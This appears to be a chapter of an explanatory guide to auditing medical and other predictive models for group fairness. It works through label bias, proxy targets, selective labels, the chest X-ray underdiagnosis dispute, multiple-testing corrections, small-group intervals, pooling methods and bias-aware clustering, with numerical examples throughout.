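Expert labels are expensive, so many datasets also include labels generated by a model. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) examined how such labels affect an audit of a model that marks the vertebrae and discs on MRI scans of the neck. They trained the model on 318 scans labelled by experts and 480 labelled by a machine, then compared its accuracy by sex, race and age on 76 further scans.

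They scored the same predictions twice, first against expert labels and then against the output of a second model trained only on expert labels, which copied how the dataset's publishers had made their machine labels. None of 63 statistical comparisons between groups was significant when scored against the expert labels, but 11 were when scored against the machine labels, all between age groups.

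On a 100-point scale of overlap, the gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 2.7 points with expert labels to 0.6 with machine labels. But the variation within groups also fell, about fourfold, because the two models had learned from many of the same scans and made similar mistakes, so even a tiny difference stood out. The average score rose from 90 to 97, but the 97 measured how closely the two models agreed, not how accurate either was.

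The 11 significant results are not exactly false alarms, because patients over 60 had the lowest scores with both sets of labels. Juni and colleagues attribute this to degeneration of the spine, which makes older necks harder to outline. But a 0.6-point difference in agreement between two models is not evidence of unfair treatment. In earlier work on breast MRI, Parikh and other colleagues found that machine labels enlarged the gap itself. Juni and colleagues advise auditors to state who or what produced the labels, and to be suspicious when scores are much higher and much closer together than scores against expert labels.

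### Group size and how recognisable a group is

The effect of wrong training labels also depends on which group's labels are wrong. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 192,000 mammograms to tell dense breast tissue from non-dense tissue. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly from the image, rather than by a social attribute. For comparison, they also split the images into random thirds, which no model could tell apart.

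In each experiment, they chose one group and changed the label from dense to non-dense for 30 percent of its patients in the second-densest category. They set the model's threshold to flag 10 percent of the images labelled non-dense in a separate validation set, using either the correct or the corrupted labels. They then measured the true positive rate against the correct labels. The rates below are for the group whose labels were corrupted.

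| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and in setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

For the two small, recognisable groups, wrong training labels alone caused most of the damage, and results for the other groups hardly changed. For Hologic, which supplied most of the images, the threshold caused most of the damage. Many dense Hologic images were now labelled non-dense, so flagging them counted as a false positive. Keeping false positives at 10 percent meant raising the threshold until the model missed almost half of the dense images.

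When the wrong labels affected a random third and the threshold also came from wrong labels, the true positive rate fell to about 83 percent in all three thirds. Comparing groups would then not reveal that the model had become worse for everyone.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain the role of recognisability with a formula. If X is the image, Y the recorded diagnosis and A the group, then

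P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

The left side is what the model tries to learn. The first term on the right is the relation between image and label within one group, and the second is the probability that the image comes from that group. When the image reveals the group, the second term is close to 1 for that group and 0 for the rest, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including any errors specific to that group's labels. When the image doesn't reveal the group, the model learns an average, and correct labels from one group dilute the errors in the other.

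They tested this on 11 combinations of a medical dataset and a way of dividing its patients into groups. In each, they first measured how well a classifier could tell the groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, then relabelled a quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy. The scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the score was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as the score rose.

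An auditor who doubts the labels can train a classifier to predict the group from the model's inputs. A high score shows that the model could have learned a bias specific to one group, but not that the labels are biased.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong one for the decision. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found such a label in a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year, without using race as an input.

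Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The program looked fair when judged on costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The program came close to sufficiency for cost but not for illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score.

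The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including obstacles to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Correcting errors in the billing records would not help, since the bills were right.

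To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Even a better program probably couldn't raise it that much, since the simulation used health outcomes that nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent, nearly double, when it predicted chronic conditions.

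Doctors made the final decision on most patients, but there is little evidence that they corrected the program's ranking. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

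Comparing predictions with the program's own labels could not have revealed this problem. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) recommend that an auditor first write down what the decision is really about and which variable the model predicts. An emergency department may want to know who needs immediate attention but use a score based partly on the resources a patient is expected to consume. A court may be interested in crime but have data only on arrests and convictions. The auditor then compares a direct measure of the real target between groups at each level of the model's score.

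That measure may also be flawed, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed with a chronic condition. Black patients' illnesses may therefore be undercounted too, in which case the true difference in health was larger than 4.8 against 3.8. The *Playbook* recommends using several measures for this reason. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they too exist only for people who came in for a test.

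### Outcomes known for only some people

A bank finds out whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants commit a crime on bail only if a judge releases them. Even if the labels in such data are correct, they cover only people whom an earlier decision maker selected, so error rates computed on those people may not hold for everyone else. This is called the selective labels problem.

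In the diabetes example, all 2,000 people took a blood test. If the health service had tested only the people the model flagged, it would have found no missed cases, and the measured true positive rate would have been 100 percent in both groups.

The problem is harder to see when doctors also test some people without symptoms. Suppose groups J and K each include 200 people with an illness, 100 with symptoms and 100 without. The model catches 90 percent of the cases with symptoms and 40 percent of those without, so its true positive rate is 65 percent in both groups. Doctors test everyone who has symptoms, but of the people without symptoms, they test half in J and a tenth in K.

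| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases with symptoms | 100 | 100 |
| of which the model catches | 90 | 90 |
| Known cases without symptoms | 50 | 10 |
| of which the model catches | 20 | 4 |
| Measured true positive rate | 110/150 = 73% | 94/110 = 85% |

The model is equally good for both groups, but it appears to be 12 points better for K because K's doctors find fewer of the difficult cases.

If the records show who had symptoms, the auditor can correct this by giving each tested person a weight of one divided by their chance of being tested. Each known case without symptoms then counts as two people in J and ten in K. The estimate becomes (90 + 40)/200, or 65 percent, in both groups.

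The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that, among people with similar records, doctors' choice of whom to test does not depend on who is ill. This fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell but doesn't record that. The second is that people of every kind have some chance of being tested. If K's doctors never tested anyone without symptoms, there would be no such cases to weight, and the auditor would have to guess how well the model detects illness in people without symptoms. A very low chance of testing is almost as bad because a few people must then represent many, as in K's estimate here, where ten people stand for a hundred.

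An auditor can check the second assumption by counting the tested people of each kind in each group. The data can't confirm the first assumption, because it concerns people with no recorded outcome. The most direct check is to test a random sample of the people whom doctors would normally leave out. If that is impossible, the auditor can compare the patients of doctors who order many tests with those of doctors who order few, provided that patients are assigned to doctors at random. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that ordinary use of a system will not correct such mistakes, because a firm that wrongly rejects a qualified person never sees how that person would have done.

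Treatment can also change the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in J and 100 in K as likely to get worse, and 60 in each group would do so without treatment. Doctors act quickly in J and prevent 30 of the 60 from getting worse, but in K they prevent only 10. Of the flagged patients, 30 then get worse in J and 50 in K, so the model's precision looks lower for J only because J got better care. To compare the groups fairly, the auditor has to estimate what would have happened without treatment, using untreated patients with similar records. That requires the same two assumptions, applied to treatment instead of testing.

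### The dispute over chest X-rays

A dispute about programs that read chest X-rays involves several of these problems. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections and on all three combined (707,626 images). They studied the label "no finding", which means that the report mentions none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate was the share of sick patients whom the model labelled "no finding", with one threshold for all patients.

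In the largest of the three collections, from a hospital in Boston, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The second collection, from Stanford, showed similar results for women and younger patients. In the third, from a research hospital, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the test data included few patients of that age.

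Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that these data could not show whether the models were biased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had divided each collection at random into training and test images, so if doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, both sets of labels would contain the mistakes. A model that had learned the mistakes might then show no gap, and a model that had avoided them might show one, as in the example of the 60 undiagnosed people. Bernhardt and colleagues thought it contradictory to blame the gap on biased training labels while trusting test labels from the same source.

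Another explanation they offered is that some groups were healthier. In the Stanford data, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14 to 21 percent of women under 40. If a group is healthier, a model will tend to score its members as healthier, so a single threshold will miss more of its sick members. The labels were also unreliable. A program had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and for "no finding" its agreement with labels made by radiologists was only 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

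Wrong test labels can mislead an audit, but they don't explain the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. If doctors had missed disease in a group and a fair model detected it, the audit would count too many false alarms in that group. In the Boston data, the groups in which the model missed the most disease had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would have raised both kinds of error.

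Differences in risk would also produce this pattern under a single threshold, so the pattern doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Suppose 100 equally ambiguous X-rays come from each of groups J and K, and the reports mention disease in 60 of J's and 40 of K's. A model that can recognise the group and minimises errors will call all of J's images diseased and all of K's clear. According to the reports, its 40 errors in J are all false alarms, and its 40 errors in K are all missed cases.

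Those records could have arisen because K really had only 40 sick patients, or because it had 60 and the doctors missed 20. The model behaves identically in both cases, and an auditor would compute the same error rates from the records. Chest X-rays make the second explanation possible, since Jones and Glocker found that a classifier could recognise age, sex and race from them with scores above 0.9.

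The difference in disease rates may well explain the age gap. It is a weaker explanation for the racial gap in underdiagnosis, because the rates for women over 40 hardly differ by race. Those rates also come from Stanford, while the racial gap comes from the Boston data.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In their original paper, they warn that the labels come from clinical records and may already contain the bias that the models then amplify. They also argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, since a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy is harmed whatever the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful, and say they are not claiming the models are fair. In the ambiguous X-rays above, the model misses every sick patient in K under either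 explanation.

The journal also published a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), and a reply from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues to their critics. Researchers still use the disputed measure. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applies it to the Boston collection and reports a difference of around 20 percent between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

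The right remedy depends on the cause. If K's patients are less often ill, a developer can adjust the threshold, though this will produce more false alarms. If doctors missed disease in K, Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again. Relabelling a random sample would also help to show which explanation is right. Radiologists who did not know the patients' groups could read the 100 ambiguous images from K, ideally alongside later scans or test results, and see whether the number showing disease was closer to 40 or 60.

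## Telling a real gap from chance

A group's measured error rate depends partly on which of its members the auditor happened to test. Even if radiologists reread 100 ambiguous X-rays and correct the labels, another 100 from the same hospital would give a somewhat different error count. Before looking for the cause of a gap, an auditor has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The standard error of a gap

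If a model's true error rate in a group is p and the auditor tests n people, the measured rate varies from one sample to the next with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true rate of 10 percent, that is 3 percentage points for 100 people and 1.5 points for 400. About 95 percent of samples fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the measured rate for the 100 will usually be between 4 and 16 percent. For two separate groups, the standard error of the gap is

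√(3² + 1.5²) = 3.35 points

By convention, auditors call a gap statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time when the true rates are equal. Here that takes a measured gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 6.6 points. But an auditor would miss a true gap of exactly 6.6 points about half the time, because about half of all samples would give a smaller one. For an 80 percent chance of detection (called power), the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 9.4 points. In practice it must be slightly larger, because the standard error grows with the error rate. If the model's true error rate were 15 percent in the smaller group and 10 percent in the larger, about two audits in three would find no significant gap.

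Testing more people from the larger group hardly helps. Even if a million were tested, the 100 people in the smaller group would still contribute 3 points of standard error, and the smallest detectable gap would be 8.4 points. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,600 people in each group.

The n in the formula is the denominator of the rate, which may be much smaller than the group. If 10 percent of a group of 1,000 people are ill, n is only 100 when estimating the share of ill people the model misses.

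### Picking the worst of many groups

Suppose an auditor tests 20 groups of 100 people, and the true error rate is 10 percent in all of them. On average, the worst group will have a measured rate of about 16 percent and the best about 5 percent, a gap of 11 points due entirely to chance. If the test of each group has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An auditor who picks the worst group and tests it as though it were the only one will therefore often report a gap that does not exist.

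The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each group's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true rates are equal, must be below 0.25 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, but the auditor will miss more real gaps, because a group of 100 now needs an error rate of about 20 percent to stand out, instead of about 16 percent.

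A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that have no real gap. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and flags the first k groups. With 20 groups and a rate of 10 percent, the cut-offs are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, the auditor flags three groups, while the Bonferroni method at the same 10 percent would flag two.

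*meval*, a toolbox for auditing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction, which relaxes the cut-off slightly after each significant result. Sutariya and Petersen applied it to the Boston chest X-rays at the centre of the underdiagnosis dispute. The racial gap in how often the model labelled sick patients "no finding" was still significant after the correction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

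Comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute reduces the number of tests, because not every pair of groups has to be tested. Women under 25, for example, are compared only with men aged 25 and over. However, the resulting gap mixes the effects of sex and age.

### Why the largest gap comes out too large

Many audits sum up all the groups in one number, such as the gap between the best and the worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every such measure they examined is biased upwards. For the variance between groups they derived the size of the bias:

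expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

In the example of 20 groups, the true rates have zero variance, but the measured rates have an expected variance of 9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points.

In simulations that divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, every measure exaggerated the differences between groups more as the number of groups increased. An auditor who compares 15 age groups and 40 language groups may therefore conclude that a model is more unequal by language than by age when it isn't.

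Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias from the variance. But the correction fails if the auditor then estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples, with replacement, from the people already tested. A group that measured 16 percent by chance will vary around 16 percent in these samples, not around 10, so they contain the sampling noise twice. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap sample. They checked how often the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true variance across 100 groups:

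| True performance and group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

One audit examined a model that predicts income from 1994 US census data. Without a correction, the model's true positive rate appeared to differ significantly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero. The oldest group made up only 0.1 percent of the test data, about 15 people, so its rate was mostly noise.

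### Many recordings of the same person

These formulas assume that each observation is independent of the others. Audits often test the same person repeatedly, as the UK police test did with its 401 volunteers. A speech recogniser that struggles with someone's accent will probably struggle with most of that person's recordings. If each person supplies m recordings, and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n recordings carry as much information as

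n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, about 41 each. If errors on recordings from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.2, the data would give about as much information as 480 independent recordings. An auditor who ignored this correlation would report standard errors a third of their proper size.

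One solution is to bootstrap people instead of recordings. The auditor draws speakers at random from each group, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group. Some speakers are drawn more than once and others not at all, and all of a speaker's recordings are included each time that speaker is drawn. The auditor then calculates the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps form the interval.

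Herlihy and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging each speaker's error rate before comparing groups. Their recordings came from an earlier study of five commercial systems, which generally made the most errors on Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction, meaning that the error rate for a combination such as Black men differs from what the separate effects of race and sex would predict. When they used one average per speaker, the intervals were much wider and the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though the differences by race and by sex remained significant. They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether there is an interaction.

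### Intervals for very small groups

An auditor should report an interval for every group, but the usual formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small groups. If a model makes no errors on ten people, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use, covers the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result, here 0 to 28 percent. For the 27 or so lighter-skinned South African women on whom Microsoft's program made no errors in 2017, it is 0 to about 12 percent.

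Bootstrapping doesn't solve this problem, because resampling ten people without errors never produces an error. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, give an extreme example from the census data, a group of two girls for whom the model never predicted a high income. The usual 95 percent interval for the difference between their share of high-income predictions and everyone else's ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points. The bootstrap gave the same interval, which is too narrow for an estimate based on two people.

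Their remedy is to choose the method according to the counts. The auditor divides people into four cells, by whether they belong to the group and which prediction they received. If every cell contains at least 30 people, the usual formula is good enough. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts by assuming that all possible rates are equally plausible, updates this assumption with the counts, and draws thousands of possible gaps from the result. For the two girls, the interval became −19.0 to +48.8 points, which is appropriately wide because two people provide little evidence.

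Across 20 random splits of the census data, this procedure flagged 1,097 gaps. When Ferrara and colleagues lowered the minimum from 30 people per cell to one, the number rose to 1,159, so about 60 of those flags depended on using the usual formula in cells too small for it to be reliable. They also compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. The fixed limit flagged some small groups in only about half of the splits. In large groups, it missed smaller gaps that were clearly not due to chance.

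### Pooling across intersecting groups

The number of groups grows quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues get 2,592 groups in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) by combining three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Herlihy and colleagues audited a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Their 5,000 test records included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 records. Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which hides any harm to them.

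Pooling uses information from related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. A simple version, called empirical Bayes, moves each group's measured rate towards the average:

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (measured rate − average)

A group's estimated error rate is a weighted average of its measured rate and the average rate across groups. The weight on the measured rate is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the spread of true rates between groups and σ is the group's standard error. Suppose the average error rate is 10 percent, τ is 3 points, and a group of 25 people has a measured rate of 24 percent. Its standard error is about 6 points, so the weight is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, and the estimate is 12.8 percent. With 400 people, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, so the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 21.2 percent.

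Structured regression, the method Herlihy and colleagues propose, takes account of what the groups have in common:

error in a group = baseline + race effect + age effect + sex effect + effect specific to that group

The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The auditor chooses the effects that best fit the measured rates, giving large groups more weight, and adds a penalty for the total size of the effects. Every group keeps its measured rate if there is no penalty, and all groups get the same rate if the penalty is very large. The auditor chooses a penalty between these extremes by cross-validation, which tests each setting on records left out of the fit.

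To check the estimates, Herlihy and colleagues drew repeated samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, for which they could calculate the true rates. Structured regression and empirical Bayes both gave estimates far more accurate than the measured rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The intervals from structured regression contained the true rate about as often as they should, and were up to 20 percent narrower than standard intervals.

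Pooling improves accuracy on average across groups, but it understates the error rate for any group that the model treats unusually badly. If the true error rate in the group of 25 were 24 percent, the pooled estimate of 12.8 percent would hide most of the problem. It is therefore safer to publish the measured rate and its interval alongside the pooled estimate.

### Bounds that hold for all groups at once

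Bonferroni takes no account of overlap between groups, so when groups share many members it is stricter than necessary. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method that allows for overlap:

1. For each group, calculate the gap between its error rate and a benchmark, such as the overall rate.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample from the whole dataset and record how far each group's gap moves.
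3. Scale these movements by group size, so that tiny groups don't dominate, and keep the largest.
4. Repeat several hundred times and find the value that the largest movement exceeds in only 5 percent of samples.
5. Convert this value back into a margin for each group, which is wider for smaller groups.

In large samples, all of the resulting bounds are correct with 95 percent probability, so the auditor can look at any group afterwards without a further correction. In small samples, the guarantee is only approximate. In one simulation, bounds designed to all be correct 90 percent of the time were all correct 84 percent of the time with 100 records and 88 percent with 1,600. The bounds were also too wide to be of much use with 100 records, confirming only 15 percent of the groups that truly met a set standard, compared with 74 percent with 1,600.

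Cherian and Candès use this strict guarantee to certify that a gap is small. To flag large gaps, they instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. They applied both methods to the COMPAS risk scores of 6,781 defendants. With the false discovery rate set at 10 percent, they searched for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, the excess was concentrated in the young. They also found that African-American defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with that rating. But when they required bounds that held for all groups at once, they could confirm for only some African-American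 groups that the reoffending rate among those rated high-risk was no lower than for white defendants.

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) test a proposed set of gaps without using the bootstrap. They give each record a weight and calculate how far the weights must move from equality for the data to match the proposed gaps. A larger move makes those gaps less plausible. In a simulation with 2,000 records in two groups, their 95 percent confidence regions contained the true values 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the basic version of Cherian and Candès's method. With ten groups, a simplified variant finished the simulation in about a second, while the bootstrap took 23 minutes.

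### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Tang and colleagues' procedure issues a certificate of fairness whenever the test finds no significant gap. This is a mistake, because a test can miss a real gap when there is too little data. A developer who supplies less data can therefore get a certificate more easily. In the example with groups of 100 and 400 people and true error rates of 15 and 10 percent, about two audits in three would end with a certificate.

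Herlihy and colleagues avoid this error in their diabetes audit. They found no significant variation between groups in the share of returning patients the model missed. Because the intervals were so wide, they attributed this to small samples and did not conclude that the rates were equal. The same caution applies to Sutariya and Petersen's X-ray audit. They found no significant racial difference in how well the model ranks images with no finding above the rest, but the test set had only about 35 images with no finding from each racial group, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate difference.

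To show that two error rates are close, an auditor must choose a tolerance, such as 5 points, assume that the true gap is larger, and look for evidence against that assumption. In the usual version of the test, the rates count as close enough only if the whole 90 percent interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points. With groups of 100 and 400 people and error rates near 10 percent, the interval extends 5.5 points on either side of the measured gap, so the auditor could not show that the rates are within 5 points of each other even if the measured rates were identical. For an 80 percent chance of success when the true rates are equal, the auditor would need about 620 people in each group.

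*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring each group by its "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval around its gap. If a gap of 9 points has an interval from 2.4 to 15.6, the score is 2.4. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. This is useful in training, where penalising every measured gap may sacrifice accuracy to fit noise in small groups. In the paper's experiments with many small groups, a penalty weighted towards well-supported gaps balanced accuracy and fairness better than existing methods. In an audit, however, a score of zero may mean either that the model treats the group equally or that the group is too small to tell. The overall score is an average across groups, so adding tiny groups can also make a model look fairer.

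### Groups too small to certify

Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the minimum group sizes for comparing shares of negative predictions. If a model gives 90 percent of the population a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before an auditor can show that it is at a disadvantage, even if all of them receive negative predictions. The probability of that happening by chance in a group of 35 is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5 percent, and in a smaller group it is too high to rule out chance.

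Collecting more data can help, but it isn't always enough. If six patients in 5,000 are Hispanic women over 80, a random sample would need more than 500,000 patients to include 620 of them. Estimating how many cases the model misses among these women would require several times as many patients.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest replacing the comparison between groups with a minimum that the model must meet for every group, such as 80 percent accuracy. The auditor must then decide what to assume when the data are inconclusive. An "optimist" passes the model unless some group is significantly below the minimum, whereas a "pessimist" passes it only if every group is significantly above. Suppose the model is right for 85 percent of a group of 50. The confidence interval runs from about 77 to 93 percent, which includes the minimum, so the optimist passes the model and the pessimist does not.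 At the same measured accuracy, the group would need about 138 people for the pessimist to pass the model.

The pessimist's rule is better where errors do serious harm, because it makes the developer responsible for gathering the evidence. But it may also block a model indefinitely because of the smallest groups, even if the model serves them well. The optimist's rule can reward a developer for not gathering evidence. When Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on increasing shares of 18 benchmark datasets, both measures tended to improve, since more data also made the models more accurate. This weakens the concern about the optimist's rule, but a developer can still avoid collecting test data. A minimum standard also leaves the original question open, since a model that is 81 percent accurate for one group and 99 percent for another would pass.

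In 2018, Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. But if the limit on this product is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule also discourages developers from collecting more data on small groups. A gap of 70 points in a group that makes up 1 percent of the data scores 0.007, but if the developer collects enough data from that group to raise its share to 20 percent, the same gap scores 0.14.

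A more practical step is to deliberately sample more people from small groups. Sutariya and Petersen built their X-ray test set this way, drawing up to 35 images with each label from each of five racial groups. If that still yields too few people, the auditor should publish the count and the interval and say that there is too little data to tell whether the model treats the group equally.

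## Searching for groups nobody has named

To sample more people from a small group, an auditor must first think of that group and find a record of who belongs to it. Often no such record exists. European Union data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, and lawyers have not settled how far the EU's AI Act relaxes these restrictions for detecting bias. Other groups are missing from the data because nobody thought of them.

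An auditor can also look for places in the data where errors are concentrated and then check who is there, without naming groups first. This assumes that the people a model treats badly resemble one another in the recorded features. If they don't, the search may find nothing, or it may find a cluster of errors that has little to do with any social group.

### How bias-aware clustering works

Clustering sorts records into sets whose members have similar features. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published a version in 2021, called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, to find users whom recommendation systems served badly. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, adapted it as follows:

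1. Set aside part of the data (they kept 20 percent) for testing.
2. Put everyone else in a single cluster.
3. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the error measure varies most from person to person.
4. Split it in two by similarity of features. For numerical features, the k-means method puts each person with the nearer of two average records. For categories, k-modes does the same with the most common values.
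5. Keep the split if both parts have at least a chosen minimum number of people. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are no clusters left to try.
7. Assign each person set aside in step 1 to the cluster with the nearest centre. Test whether each cluster's error rate differs from everyone else's, correcting for the number of clusters.

When each prediction is either right or wrong, the standard deviation of the errors is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the cluster's error rate. It is largest when p is 50 percent, so step 3 picks the cluster whose error rate is closest to 50 percent. That cluster may combine people for whom the model is nearly always right with people for whom it is nearly always wrong.

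The published procedure also requires at least one part to have an average error no lower than the original cluster's. This is always true, because the original average lies between the averages of the two parts. In practice, only the minimum size stops the splitting, so it largely determines how many clusters the auditor gets. Holstege and colleagues try several minimum sizes and keep the one that best separates clusters with high and low values.

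In their version, the errors determine which cluster to split but not where to split it. The City of Amsterdam, which tried the method as a tool for checking its own algorithms, also adds the error as a feature, so that two people count as more alike if the model was wrong about both. If this feature is weighted too heavily, the clusters separate wrong predictions from right ones, and their members have little else in common.

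### A small run

Suppose a lender's model predicted whether 1,500 borrowers would repay, and an auditor sets 500 aside. The model was wrong about 140 of the other 1,000. The first split separates cluster A, 600 people, most of whom have held their jobs for years, from cluster B, 400 people, most of whom have started new ones. The error rate is 8 percent in A and 23 percent in B. The standard deviation of the errors is 0.27 in A and 0.42 in B, so B is split next.

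B splits into C, with 250 people and an error rate of 12 percent, and D, with 150 people and an error rate of 41 percent. D now has the highest standard deviation, but splitting it would produce parts of 90 and 60 people. The minimum is 100, so D stays whole. Splitting C or A would also produce parts that are too small, so the search ends.

| Cluster | People used in the search | Errors | People set aside | Errors |
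|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 48 (8%) | 300 | 27 (9%) |
| C | 250 | 30 (12%) | 125 | 16 (13%) |
| D | 150 | 62 (41%) | 75 | 24 (32%) |

Among the people used in the search, D's error rate is 32 points higher than everyone else's. Among the people held out of the search, the gap is 22 points, which is far too large to attribute to chance even after correcting for three tests. The auditor should report the 22 points, because the search favoured clusters that happened to have high error rates in the first set.

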